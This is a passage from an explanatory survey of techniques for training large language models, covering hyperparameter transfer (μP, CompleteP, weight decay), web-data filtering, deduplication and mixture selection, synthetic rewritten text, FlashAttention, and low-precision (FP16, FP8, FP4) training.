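In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. They showed mathematically that ordinary random filters gradually average away the image's spatial pattern. To prevent this, they initialized each filter with nonzero weights only at its center. They also made the weight matrices orthogonal, so that each one rotates vectors without stretching them.

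A 10,000-layer network trained from these starting weights, with no normalization or residual connections, reached 99% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82% on CIFAR-10. In a separate test with 4,000 layers, a network that started with orthogonal weights reached 95% on the digits after 10,000 training steps, while one that started with ordinary random weights of the same variance was below 60% after 90,000.

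This changed practice very little, mainly because accuracy stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network that kept its images at a higher resolution scored 89.9% on CIFAR-10, well above the 10,000-layer one. Developers could also already train deep networks using normalization and residual connections. Normalization keeps correcting the signals throughout training, whereas an initialization controls only how they start. Xiao and colleagues concluded that normalization and residual connections probably do more than make deep networks trainable.

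### Step sizes in wider networks

The best learning rate also depends on a network's size, but developers can afford many trial runs only with small models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *Tensor Programs V* that the best rate for a simple image network changed by a factor of about ten between widths of 256 and 8,192.

Random initial weights and their updates add up differently in a unit's sum, which has n products of a weight and an input. At the start of training, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is proportional to √n times the size of a typical weight. In an update, the gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so the n changes tend to move the sum in the same direction and their total is proportional to n.

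Each step of Adam moves every weight by about η, the learning rate. If a unit sums n weighted inputs, each about 1 in size, a single step changes that sum by about nη. With η = 0.001, the change is 0.26 at a width of 256 but 4.1 at a width of 4,096. To keep the change at 0.26, the wider network needs a learning rate of 0.0000625, a sixteenth as large.

Lowering the rate for the whole network would cause a different problem. Each token selects a single row of the embedding table, so updates there do not grow with width, and a lower rate would leave the embeddings almost untrained. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, therefore has separate rules for different weights. Yang and colleagues derived them by requiring every layer to learn as fast as possible without blowing up as the width goes to infinity. With Adam, the rules for width n are:

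| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and biases | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hidden layers | ∝ 1/n | ∝ 1/n | Fixed | ∝ 1/n |
| Output layer | ∝ 1/n | ∝ 1/n² | Fixed | ∝ 1/n |

μP also divides attention logits by k, the length of a query, instead of √k. Training makes queries and keys line up, so their products no longer cancel as they do at random.

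With these rules, the best learning rate stayed nearly the same across widths, so a developer could tune a small proxy model and copy its settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tested this on a translation model with 40 million weights, using settings copied from a model a quarter as wide. Training diverged under the standard rules. Under μP, the copied settings gave a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 35.00 from tuning the full model with the same total compute.

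In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a proxy with about 40 million weights and a width of 256, then used its settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the pretraining. The resulting model had a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings, and did about as well as OpenAI's 13-billion-weight model. Yang and colleagues disclosed that the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake and did its arithmetic at lower precision. The test shows that copied settings work at that scale, but these differences may account for some of the improvement.

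*YuLan-Mini* lists Cerebras-GPT and MiniCPM as typical examples of models trained with the method. Meta trained Llama 4 with an internal technique called MetaP, which probably scales learning rates in a similar way.

### Deeper networks

μP was derived for width, and Yang and colleagues had only experiments to support copying settings between networks of different depths. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared ways of extending it. The candidates multiply the output of each block by a factor that shrinks with the number of layers, L:

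x + F(x)/L^α

One group of theorists had argued that α = 0.5 worked best and that no value would let developers copy settings exactly, while another favored α = 1. With α = 0.5, the learning rate in the blocks also has to shrink as 1/√L. In a very deep network, each block's weights then barely move from their random starting values, and the block's output depends almost linearly on those weights. With α = 1, the learning rate does not have to shrink with depth, so every block can learn more.

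Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate stayed steady across depths only with α = 1, a version they named CompleteP. At 1.9 billion weights, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than μP when each model had its best shape, and 34.4% less when the models had 179 layers. Many developers follow Kaplan and colleagues in making their models about 100 times as wide as they are deep. With CompleteP, a width-to-depth ratio of about 10 was still close to the best, which suggests that unsuitable settings had made deeper models perform worse in earlier comparisons.

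The benefit is smaller in some other recipes. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a depth correction kept the best learning rate at about 0.015 as models grew from 8 to 24 layers. Without it, the best rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008. But the two versions reached about the same loss once tuned, so the correction saved only tuning. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that one heavily normalized design needed corrections for width but perhaps not for depth.

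### The role of weight decay

μP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs and that the weights themselves do not. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, checked this by comparing the percentage change in a layer's output with the percentage change in its weights. Under μP's assumption, the first should exceed the second by a factor proportional to √n. This was true at the start of training in Llama-style models, but the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width.

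Large batches are one likely reason. An update combines gradients from every token in the batch, but only a token's own contribution lines up fully with its input. In a simplified calculation, the random contributions from the other tokens are about √(B/n) times as large, where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the width. For a million tokens and a width of 2,048, this factor is about 23. The theory behind μP takes the limit of infinite width, where this factor is negligible.

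Once the ratio is 1, wide and narrow networks need the same percentage updates, so μP's smaller steps are a mistake, which weight decay can correct. In AdamW, updates grow the weights and decay shrinks them until the two effects balance. The percentage update is then proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the decay strength. For a network 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the percentage updates settle at a quarter of their size in the narrow network. If the developer also multiplies λ by 16, they settle at the same size as in the narrow network. Several groups had already found by experiment that learning rates carry over well only when λ is increased this way, but had not noticed that this contradicts μP.

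Kosson and colleagues argue that μP mostly acts as an extra warmup in long runs. When they replaced its scaling with a stronger, exponential warmup, learning rates carried over nearly as well. Lengthening the usual linear warmup did not work. The finding undermines the standard explanation of μP more than the case for using it, since μP with adjusted weight decay still gave slightly more stable training at high learning rates. The experiments covered only AdamW, and the largest language models had about a billion weights.

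### Calculation and tuning

None of these derivations used knowledge of what a trained network represents, but some left more to be determined by experiment than others.

| Work | Main assumption | Derived before testing | Left to experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glorot and Bengio | Units respond linearly | A starting variance that roughly preserves signals and gradients | Learning rate and depth |
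| He and colleagues | Sums are symmetric around zero | The missing factor of 2 for ReLU | Learning rate and useful depth |
| Schoenholz and colleagues | Layers are very wide | The scale of trainable depth, and the limit from dropout | The multiple of six, and learning rates |
| Yang and colleagues | Updates line up with inputs | How learning rates should change with width | The best settings for the proxy, and weight decay |
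| Dey and colleagues | Width and depth are both very large | Candidate rules for depth | Which rule works best |

The theory gives proportions, but developers still have to find the constants by experiment. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023), a language model with 3 billion weights, used a random search on a 40-million-weight proxy to set the base learning rate, the spread of the starting weights, and multipliers for the embeddings and output logits. In a trial on a 111-million-weight model, the new settings and a larger batch together reached the baseline's loss with 2.86 times less compute. The developers also warned that a proxy trained with too small a batch gives a poor learning rate for the large model. *YuLan-Mini* (2024) adopted μP after settings from a 50-million-weight proxy proved unstable at full size, but its developers still searched for a batch size and learning rate.

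Following the theory more closely does not always help. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tested several versions of μP on models that combine attention with state-space layers. Even after training had converged, the version most faithful to the theory had a loss 5 to 8% higher than that of a simple version.

Yang and colleagues also pointed out a gap in their theory. Copying settings from a small model to a large one is useful only if the two have nearly the same best settings even though the small model performs much worse. Their experiments showed that such small models exist, but the theory did not explain why the best settings stop changing with width so much sooner than the loss does.

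## Filtering, deduplicating and mixing training data

Developers also use small models to choose training text for large ones. Most of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots taken since 2007. Much of the archive is spam, menus or copies, so developers discard nearly all of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that started with 252.6 billion pages. Of every 1,000 pages, 154 passed the rule-based filters. Removing exact copies left 51, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 38. About 12 of the 1,000 went into the main training text.

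### Text extraction and simple rules

Common Crawl stores pages as HTML, so a program first has to separate the main text from menus and other clutter. The archive also supplies a ready-made text version. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared this version with the output of two open-source extraction programs by training models with 1.4 billion weights on each. Averaged over 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score, the ready-made text gave 20.7 and the two programs gave 24.1 and 24.5. Li and colleagues chose the program with 24.1 because it ran eight times as fast as the other. The comparison was part of a series of 416 experiments that varied the data and kept the training recipe fixed at each model size.

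In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 15 trillion tokens in much the same way. For each candidate version of the data, they trained two models of 1.71 billion weights, usually on about 28 billion tokens, and compared average scores on eight benchmarks. The two models started from different random weights and trained on different samples of the text, which reduced the effect of luck. The project trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

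The pipeline of Penedo and colleagues first drops pages from a blocklist of adult sites, pages that a language classifier does not recognize as English, and pages with too much repetition. People had written most earlier rules of this kind after looking at bad pages. Penedo's team instead computed more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, for a better and a worse collection of web text. They set a threshold wherever the two clearly differed, which gave them 16 candidate rules. They tested these in training runs and kept three, one of which drops any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end with punctuation. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

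### Finding near-copies

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word passage about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web text. They trained models of 1.5 billion weights on C4 with and without its duplicates. When the model trained on the original text wrote without a prompt, 1.9% of its tokens belonged to long passages copied word for word from the training data. Removing duplicates cut this to 0.1–0.2%, and the models trained on the deduplicated text predicted new text about as well or better. Duplicates had also skewed evaluation in favor of models that memorize, because 4.6% of C4's validation examples had a near-copy in the training set.

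Exact copies are easy to find, but many copies differ by a date or a place name. The usual method for finding these near-copies is MinHash. Suppose one page reads "book your cheap flight to Basel today" and another has Dublin in place of Basel. Each page contains six pairs of neighboring words, and four of those pairs appear in both. The two pages contain eight distinct pairs in total, so their Jaccard index, a measure of similarity, is 4/8, or 0.5.

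Comparing billions of pages with each other in this way would take far too long, so MinHash gives each page a short signature. A hash function assigns every word pair a fixed but random-looking number, and the signature is the smallest number on the page. Each of the eight pairs is equally likely to have the smallest number. If the pair that has it is one of the four that the pages share, their signatures match; otherwise they differ. The chance of a match is therefore 4/8, the same as the pages' similarity.

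Penedo and colleagues used runs of five words and 112 hash functions, divided into 14 groups of eight. Their program treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For pages with similarity s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 77% for 0.75 and more than 99.9% for 0.9. The software only has to look for identical groups of numbers, which is fast even for billions of pages.

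### Copies across snapshots

Penedo and colleagues got a much better model by removing duplicates within each of 96 snapshots than by removing them across all the snapshots together, which they had expected to work best. To remove duplicates across snapshots, they started with the newest and worked backward, deleting pages that a newer snapshot already contained. This reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but a model trained on 350 billion of them did little better than one trained on data with all the duplicates left in. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens.

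To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth of it that had survived and another on the text they had deleted. The model trained on the deleted text performed better. They read samples and found more ads and incoherent lists of keywords in the surviving text. A likely reason is that good pages stay online for years and appear in many snapshots. Working backward deletes those pages from the old snapshots and leaves the ones that soon vanished.

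Some later developers have used the number of copies as a sign of quality. *FineWeb2* (2025) removes duplicates across all snapshots in each language, then repeats some pages based on how many copies they had. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which a page with two to five copies counts three times and one with more than a thousand counts ten times. Its developers chose these numbers by rule of thumb and small experiments. The Olmo 3 team removed all duplicates but repeated the pages that a quality classifier rated highest, up to seven times. Some developers still delete duplicates everywhere. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) defends this, arguing that losing some good pages is acceptable when the collection is large enough.

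### Quality classifiers

Rules can't distinguish a clear explanation from a dull advertisement written in full sentences, so Penedo and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favor highly technical pages. Rating the whole collection with Llama would have cost too much, so they used a small existing network to turn each page into a vector and fitted a linear formula that predicted Llama's rating from the vector. Keeping pages with a predicted rating of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, called FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on 350 billion of these tokens scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on ordinary FineWeb. The formula relies on what the small network has learned, but nobody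 had to know what the numbers in its vectors represent.

Li and colleagues compared several kinds of filter on models with 1.4 billion weights.

| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on vectors from a language network | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
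| Pages that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Pages where the right word is often among the model's top guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText word classifier | 30.2 |

The winner, fastText, is one of the simplest. It looks at single words and pairs of neighboring words and learns which are typical of good examples. Its results depended heavily on the choice of examples. Models of 6.9 billion weights had an average score of 35.7 when the classifier was trained to recognize Wikipedia, and 41.0 when it was trained on answers to instructions plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited help in picking good training text.

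*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that such classifiers help mainly by removing large amounts of bad text. Because small, excellent collections lack variety, it recommends using them more as examples for a classifier than as training text.

### Mixture weights

Developers then decide how much web text, code, mathematics and other material to include. The makers of the Pile, an open collection with 22 sources, had set its proportions by judgment. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, adjusted them automatically:

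1. Train a small reference model on the original mixture.
2. Train a second small model, and measure how much higher its loss is than the reference model's on each source. Count the difference as zero if it is negative.
3. Multiply each source's weight by e raised to this excess loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. Repeat this at every training step.
4. Average the weights over the run and use them for the large model.

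If two sources each have a weight of 0.5 and their excess losses are 0.2 and 0, the new weights are about 0.55 and 0.45. Without subtracting the reference loss, the method would shift weight toward text whose loss stays high because it is unpredictable however long a model trains on it.

Using small models with 280 million weights, the method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. A model with 8 billion weights trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 points higher on average over five tasks than one trained on the original mixture, and it matched that model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. But when Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure with a small model of 1 billion weights, the share of a different web source increased most. There may be several good mixtures, or the mixture the method chooses may depend on the size of the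 small model.

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 512 models with 1 million weights each, giving every model 1 billion tokens from a different random mixture of sources. It then fitted a regression to predict the loss on web text from the mixture, used it to evaluate a huge number of other mixtures, and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. To check the predictions, it trained 64 models with 1 billion weights each on mixtures that had not been used to fit the regression. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 97%. Training all 512 small models took about 2% as much compute as training one of the large ones.

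The chosen mixture averaged 47.3 on 14 tasks, compared with 45.1 for the Pile's original proportions and 46.8 for DoReMi's. Training on the Pile's web text alone also gave 46.8, so most of the improvement over the original proportions could be had without fitting a regression. Loss on web text was a better guide to performance than loss on Wikipedia, which Liu and colleagues had expected to be the best. Li and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia, books and other prized sources raised scores when the web data was poorly filtered, but lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9 when they used their best-filtered data.

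The Olmo 3 team combined these methods. It sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, trained groups of models with 30 million weights each on different mixtures, and used regressions to choose the proportions. The resulting mixture favored science and software. In a test with a model of 1 billion weights, the new web mixture improved average performance but slightly worsened it on 13 of 54 tasks. When the team set the procedure to emphasize mathematics or coding, it produced mixtures that favored tests of those skills.

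### Rewritten text

A language model can also improve web pages by rewriting them. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half original web text. Turning pages into mathematical word problems gave an average score of 15.31 on 12 benchmarks, and turning them into tables gave 14.83. The best-filtered web data, from Li and colleagues, gave 13.77. In repeated runs with different random seeds, scores varied by less than half a point.

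A model with 1 billion weights was large enough to do the rewriting, and versions with up to 27 billion weights mostly gave no further improvement. Models trained on SmolLM2's output were better than those trained on Qwen 3's, even though Qwen 3 always wrote both a problem and a solution while SmolLM2 completed only 68% of its solutions. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety in SmolLM2's output, since 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs began with the same word. Training on rewritten text alone gave worse results than mixing it with other text, mainly on tests of everyday reasoning.

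Recent pipelines combine filtering, deduplication and mixing. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using all three, along with synthetic text, to build a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens that draws on FineWeb2 and another open web collection.

It is less clear whether synthetic text can replace web text. *It's All Training* (2026) compared models of 600 million weights trained on SYNTH, a fully synthetic collection, with models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs. The SYNTH models scored 11 to 17 points higher, even after the others had extra training in following instructions. In the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, however, SYNTH scored 10.03, well below filtered web text. The two studies used different comparison texts and tests. SYNTH includes many questions and answers, so it may help most on tests where knowing how to answer in a particular format improves the score.

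### How much progress comes from data

Millidge observes that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, which came out about two years earlier, even though their architectures and training setups are almost the same. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people measure. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 might well do better on subjects that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Laboratories also pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

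Millidge argued from experience and allowed for exceptions, including reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 doesn't separate the quality of the data from the quantity. Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training models of 6.9 billion weights with one recipe, each on 280 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3% on MMLU, and the one trained on their own collection scored 50.8%. Llama 2's 7-billion-weight version scored 45.8% after training on seven times as many tokens. In the later experiment that paired recipes and text collections from different years, data mattered more than recipes, at least for small models.

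In the same figures, Llama 2 was still slightly ahead on an average of 53 tasks, with 34.1 against 31.8, so the answer depends heavily on the test. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the high MMLU score, because it did not fall when Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they could find. A more likely explanation is that their classifier tends to select text that explains things and answers questions, as MMLU requires.

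Developers sometimes openly design training data to raise a benchmark score. The Olmo 3 team took the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, and generated 100 similar problems from each. In a short test run, adding this material raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and the score on a different set of math problems by 13.9 points, so the model had learned more than the style of MATH problems. To avoid fitting the benchmarks too closely, the team did not use four others when making development decisions.

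Developers made these choices by reading text, counting words and comparing models' scores, which is one reason some researchers expect data work to be well suited to automation. Comparing scores from small models is useful only if the datasets would rank in the same order with large models. Across ten methods, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the scores of models with 412 million and 6.9 billion weights, and 0.98 between those with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion.

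Much larger training budgets might reverse some rankings. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) trained models for many passes on 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text. Among models with at least 330 million weights and enough training, those trained on the unfiltered text had the lowest loss. A large model even benefited from extra pages with their words in random order, perhaps because it could still learn which words occur together. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text, or about 14 million tokens, so part of its disadvantage was that the model ran out of new material.

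Mohri and colleagues estimated that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their full crawl would beat a standard set of filtering rules only at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They extrapolated this figure from samples of at most 10 billion tokens and did not test mixture-of-experts models or synthetic data. Filtering is therefore still worthwhile at today's budgets, but its advantage probably shrinks as models grow. A test on very small models would not reveal this, because models with 15 million weights trained on the unfiltered text showed no sign of ever catching up with those trained on four of the five filtered versions.

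## Faster attention and low-precision arithmetic

Better data and optimizers reduce the number of FLOPs a model needs. Engineers have also found ways to do the same FLOPs in less time. Two important examples are FlashAttention, which arranges the attention computation to suit the chip, and the move from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now 4 bits.

### Attention and memory traffic

Most developers train on GPUs, chips that have a large main memory and much smaller, faster memories next to the arithmetic units. Nvidia's A100 has at least 40 gigabytes of main memory, but only 192 kilobytes of fast memory beside each of its 108 processors. According to *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), the A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second when it multiplies 16-bit matrices, while its main memory delivers at most 2 trillion bytes a second. The chip could therefore do about 156 operations in the time it takes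 to fetch one byte.

With 8,192 tokens, the table of attention scores has one entry for each pair of a query and a key, which makes 8,192², or about 67 million. At two bytes each, the entries take up 134 megabytes for a single attention head. If each vector has 128 numbers, the queries, keys, values and outputs take up only 8.4 megabytes altogether.

Standard software wrote the scores to main memory, read them back to apply the softmax, wrote the resulting shares, and read those back to multiply them by the values. This moved 537 megabytes, which took an A100 at least 0.27 milliseconds. The two matrix multiplications needed 34 billion operations, or 0.11 milliseconds at full speed, so the arithmetic units were idle most of the time. Researchers had proposed many approximations that skipped some of the arithmetic, but these often saved little time because memory traffic was the bottleneck.

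### How FlashAttention works

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided writing the table of scores to main memory at all. The 2023 version works in this order:

1. Cut the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in fast memory.
2. Load one block of queries, then one block of keys with its values.
3. Compute the scores for these blocks. For each query, update the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of the values (O).
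4. Repeat with the next block of keys and values.
5. After the last block, divide O by ℓ and write the result to main memory.

Step 3 is the hard part, because the softmax divides by a sum over all the scores and the chip has seen only some of them. Software also subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, to keep the numbers from overflowing, and a later block may contain a larger one. For a new block with scores s and values v, the update is

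new m = max(old m, largest s)

new ℓ = e^(old m − new m) × (old ℓ) + sum of e^(s − new m)

new O = e^(old m − new m) × (old O) + sum of e^(s − new m) × v

Suppose the first block has scores 1 and 2 with values 10 and 20. Then m = 2, ℓ = 1.37 and O = 23.7. If the second block has a score of 4 with a value of 30, multiplying the old sums by e⁻² and adding the new terms gives ℓ = 1.19 and O = 33.2. Dividing O by ℓ gives 28.0, the same as an ordinary softmax over all three scores.

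Training needs the softmax shares again to calculate gradients. FlashAttention keeps only a small summary for each query and recomputes the shares block by block. In a test with a medium-sized GPT-2 and 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention increased the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

Dao and colleagues built FlashAttention from known techniques and an analysis of where the chip lost time. It produces the same output as standard attention, except for rounding. It would run just as fast with random weights, since it makes no use of what the weights represent.

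FlashAttention's effect on the speed of a whole training run depends on what it is compared with. The smallest GPT-2 took 9.5 days to train with Hugging Face's widely used software, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention, which was therefore 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face's software and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM. For BERT, which used texts of only 512 tokens, training with FlashAttention was 15% faster than the existing speed record.

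### New versions for new chips

The first version of FlashAttention used only 25 to 40% of the A100's peak speed. On that chip, an operation outside a matrix multiplication takes as long as 16 inside one, so for the second version Dao removed some of these slow operations and divided the work better among the chip's processors. Each new generation of chips then required another redesign.

| Version | Chip | Highest share of peak speed |
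|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 71% |

The H100 can move data, multiply matrices and compute softmaxes at the same time, and *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) rearranged the steps of attention so that these operations overlap. The B200 more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but computes the exponentials in softmax no faster per clock cycle, so they became a bottleneck. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues) calculates 10 to 25% of them with a polynomial on other parts of the chip. The polynomial is less accurate than the dedicated hardware, but rounding to 16 bits removes nearly all of the difference. *FlashAttention-4* reaches 1,613 trillion operations a second.

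Little speed is left to gain on that chip. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) improved on FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average. In one profile of their program, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so removing all the idle time would add only about 3.7% to its speed. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated search with AI agents, notes that improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep hardware expertise and repeated debugging.

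### Range and rounding

Computers store a number in floating point as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. More exponent bits allow larger and smaller numbers, and more fraction bits put the available numbers closer together.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
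| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| FP8 (one common version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

Shorter numbers take up less memory, and chips can multiply them faster. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) describes how to train with 16-bit numbers (FP16) without losing accuracy. One network, which located objects in photographs, failed to train in FP16 because many of its gradients were smaller than 2⁻²⁴, the smallest positive number in FP16, and became zero. A histogram of the gradients showed this, and also showed that much of FP16's upper range went unused.

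The remedy was to multiply the loss by 8 before calculating the gradients, which made every gradient eight times as large, and then to divide the gradients by 8 before updating the weights. With this loss scaling, the network scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. The team could therefore tell that gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ had mattered without knowing what any of them did.

Rounding caused a second problem. In FP16, adding 0.0003 to a weight of 1 gives 1, no matter how many times it is repeated. Narang and colleagues therefore kept a master copy of the weights in FP32 and applied the updates to that copy. When they updated FP16 weights directly, the accuracy of a Mandarin speech model fell by 80% in relative terms.

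Current software adjusts the scale automatically, raising it until a number overflows and then lowering it. BF16 makes this unnecessary because, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* explains, it has the same range as FP32. Rounding can still cause problems, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyzes failures that involve FlashAttention.

### Eight bits

With 8 bits, one multiplier for a whole table of numbers is no longer enough. If the largest entry is 1,000, scaling it down to 448 also shrinks an entry of 0.002 to 0.0009, which FP8 rounds to zero. If the small entry instead shares a multiplier only with neighbors whose largest value is 0.1, it scales to 8.96 and rounds to 9, and dividing by the multiplier gives 0.00201.

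DeepSeek used this kind of block scaling to train DeepSeek-V3. Each run of 128 activations (the numbers passing between layers) has its own multiplier, and so does each 128 × 128 block of weights. H100-family GPUs keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding products of 8-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's code regularly moves the partial sums to FP32. The embeddings, normalization and attention stayed in higher precision, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

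DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that, in trials on two smaller models with about a trillion tokens, the loss from 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which it considered well within the normal variation between runs. The trial models had 16 billion and 230 billion weights, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Nvidia had supported 8-bit training for some time, but no large open model had used it. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's need for custom programs as evidence that earlier 8-bit methods were not stable enough to be economical.

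### Four bits

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia gave every 16 numbers their own 8-bit multiplier and added four safeguards:

- About 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, stay in higher precision.
- Weights share multipliers in square blocks, so that the forward and backward calculations use the same rounded weights.
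- Before calculating the gradients for the weights, the code mixes groups of numbers to spread out extreme values. A simple mixing of this kind turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4).
- Gradients round up or down at random. A value of 2.3 becomes 2 with a probability of 70% and 3 with a probability of 30%, so it is right on average.

Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens this way. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, against 62.62% for an 8-bit version, but did worse on code, at 56.7% against 59.5%. Its loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit version's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end.

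That gap is larger than it sounds, because most of the loss is unavoidable. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model of this size would already be within 1.5% of its final loss after about 3.8 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from different data and a different architecture, but it suggests that a small percentage difference in loss can cancel a large saving from lower precision. Nvidia found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training closes much of the gap.

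In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia trained a much larger model in 4 bits, a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion weights, on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much 4-bit training raised the loss, the developers continued training from three checkpoints in BF16 for 74 billion tokens each. The loss differed by less than 0.4% on average, although short BF16 branches can only approximate a full BF16 run. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit numbers to attention and the optimizer's stored averages. The loss stays within 0.838% of the BF16 loss, but only for models with up to 3 billion weights.

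The safeguards are still necessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained a model with 8 billion weights to a loss less than 1.2% above that of BF16 training. When they put all its layers in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first, so short tests could catch severe failures but could not identify the best recipe.

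### Counting the gains

Systems work of this kind does not reduce the FLOPs needed to reach a given loss. FlashAttention slightly increases them, and so does low precision if the loss ends up higher. The benefit appears in a different place:

training time = FLOPs needed / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. FlashAttention raises utilization, while low precision gives access to a higher peak. Nvidia's recent chips have a 4-bit peak four to six times their BF16 peak, but whole training runs speed up much less because much of the time goes to work that stays in higher precision or to converting numbers between formats. In *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), the speedup over BF16 was about 20%, equivalent to running only 22% of the original training time four times faster.

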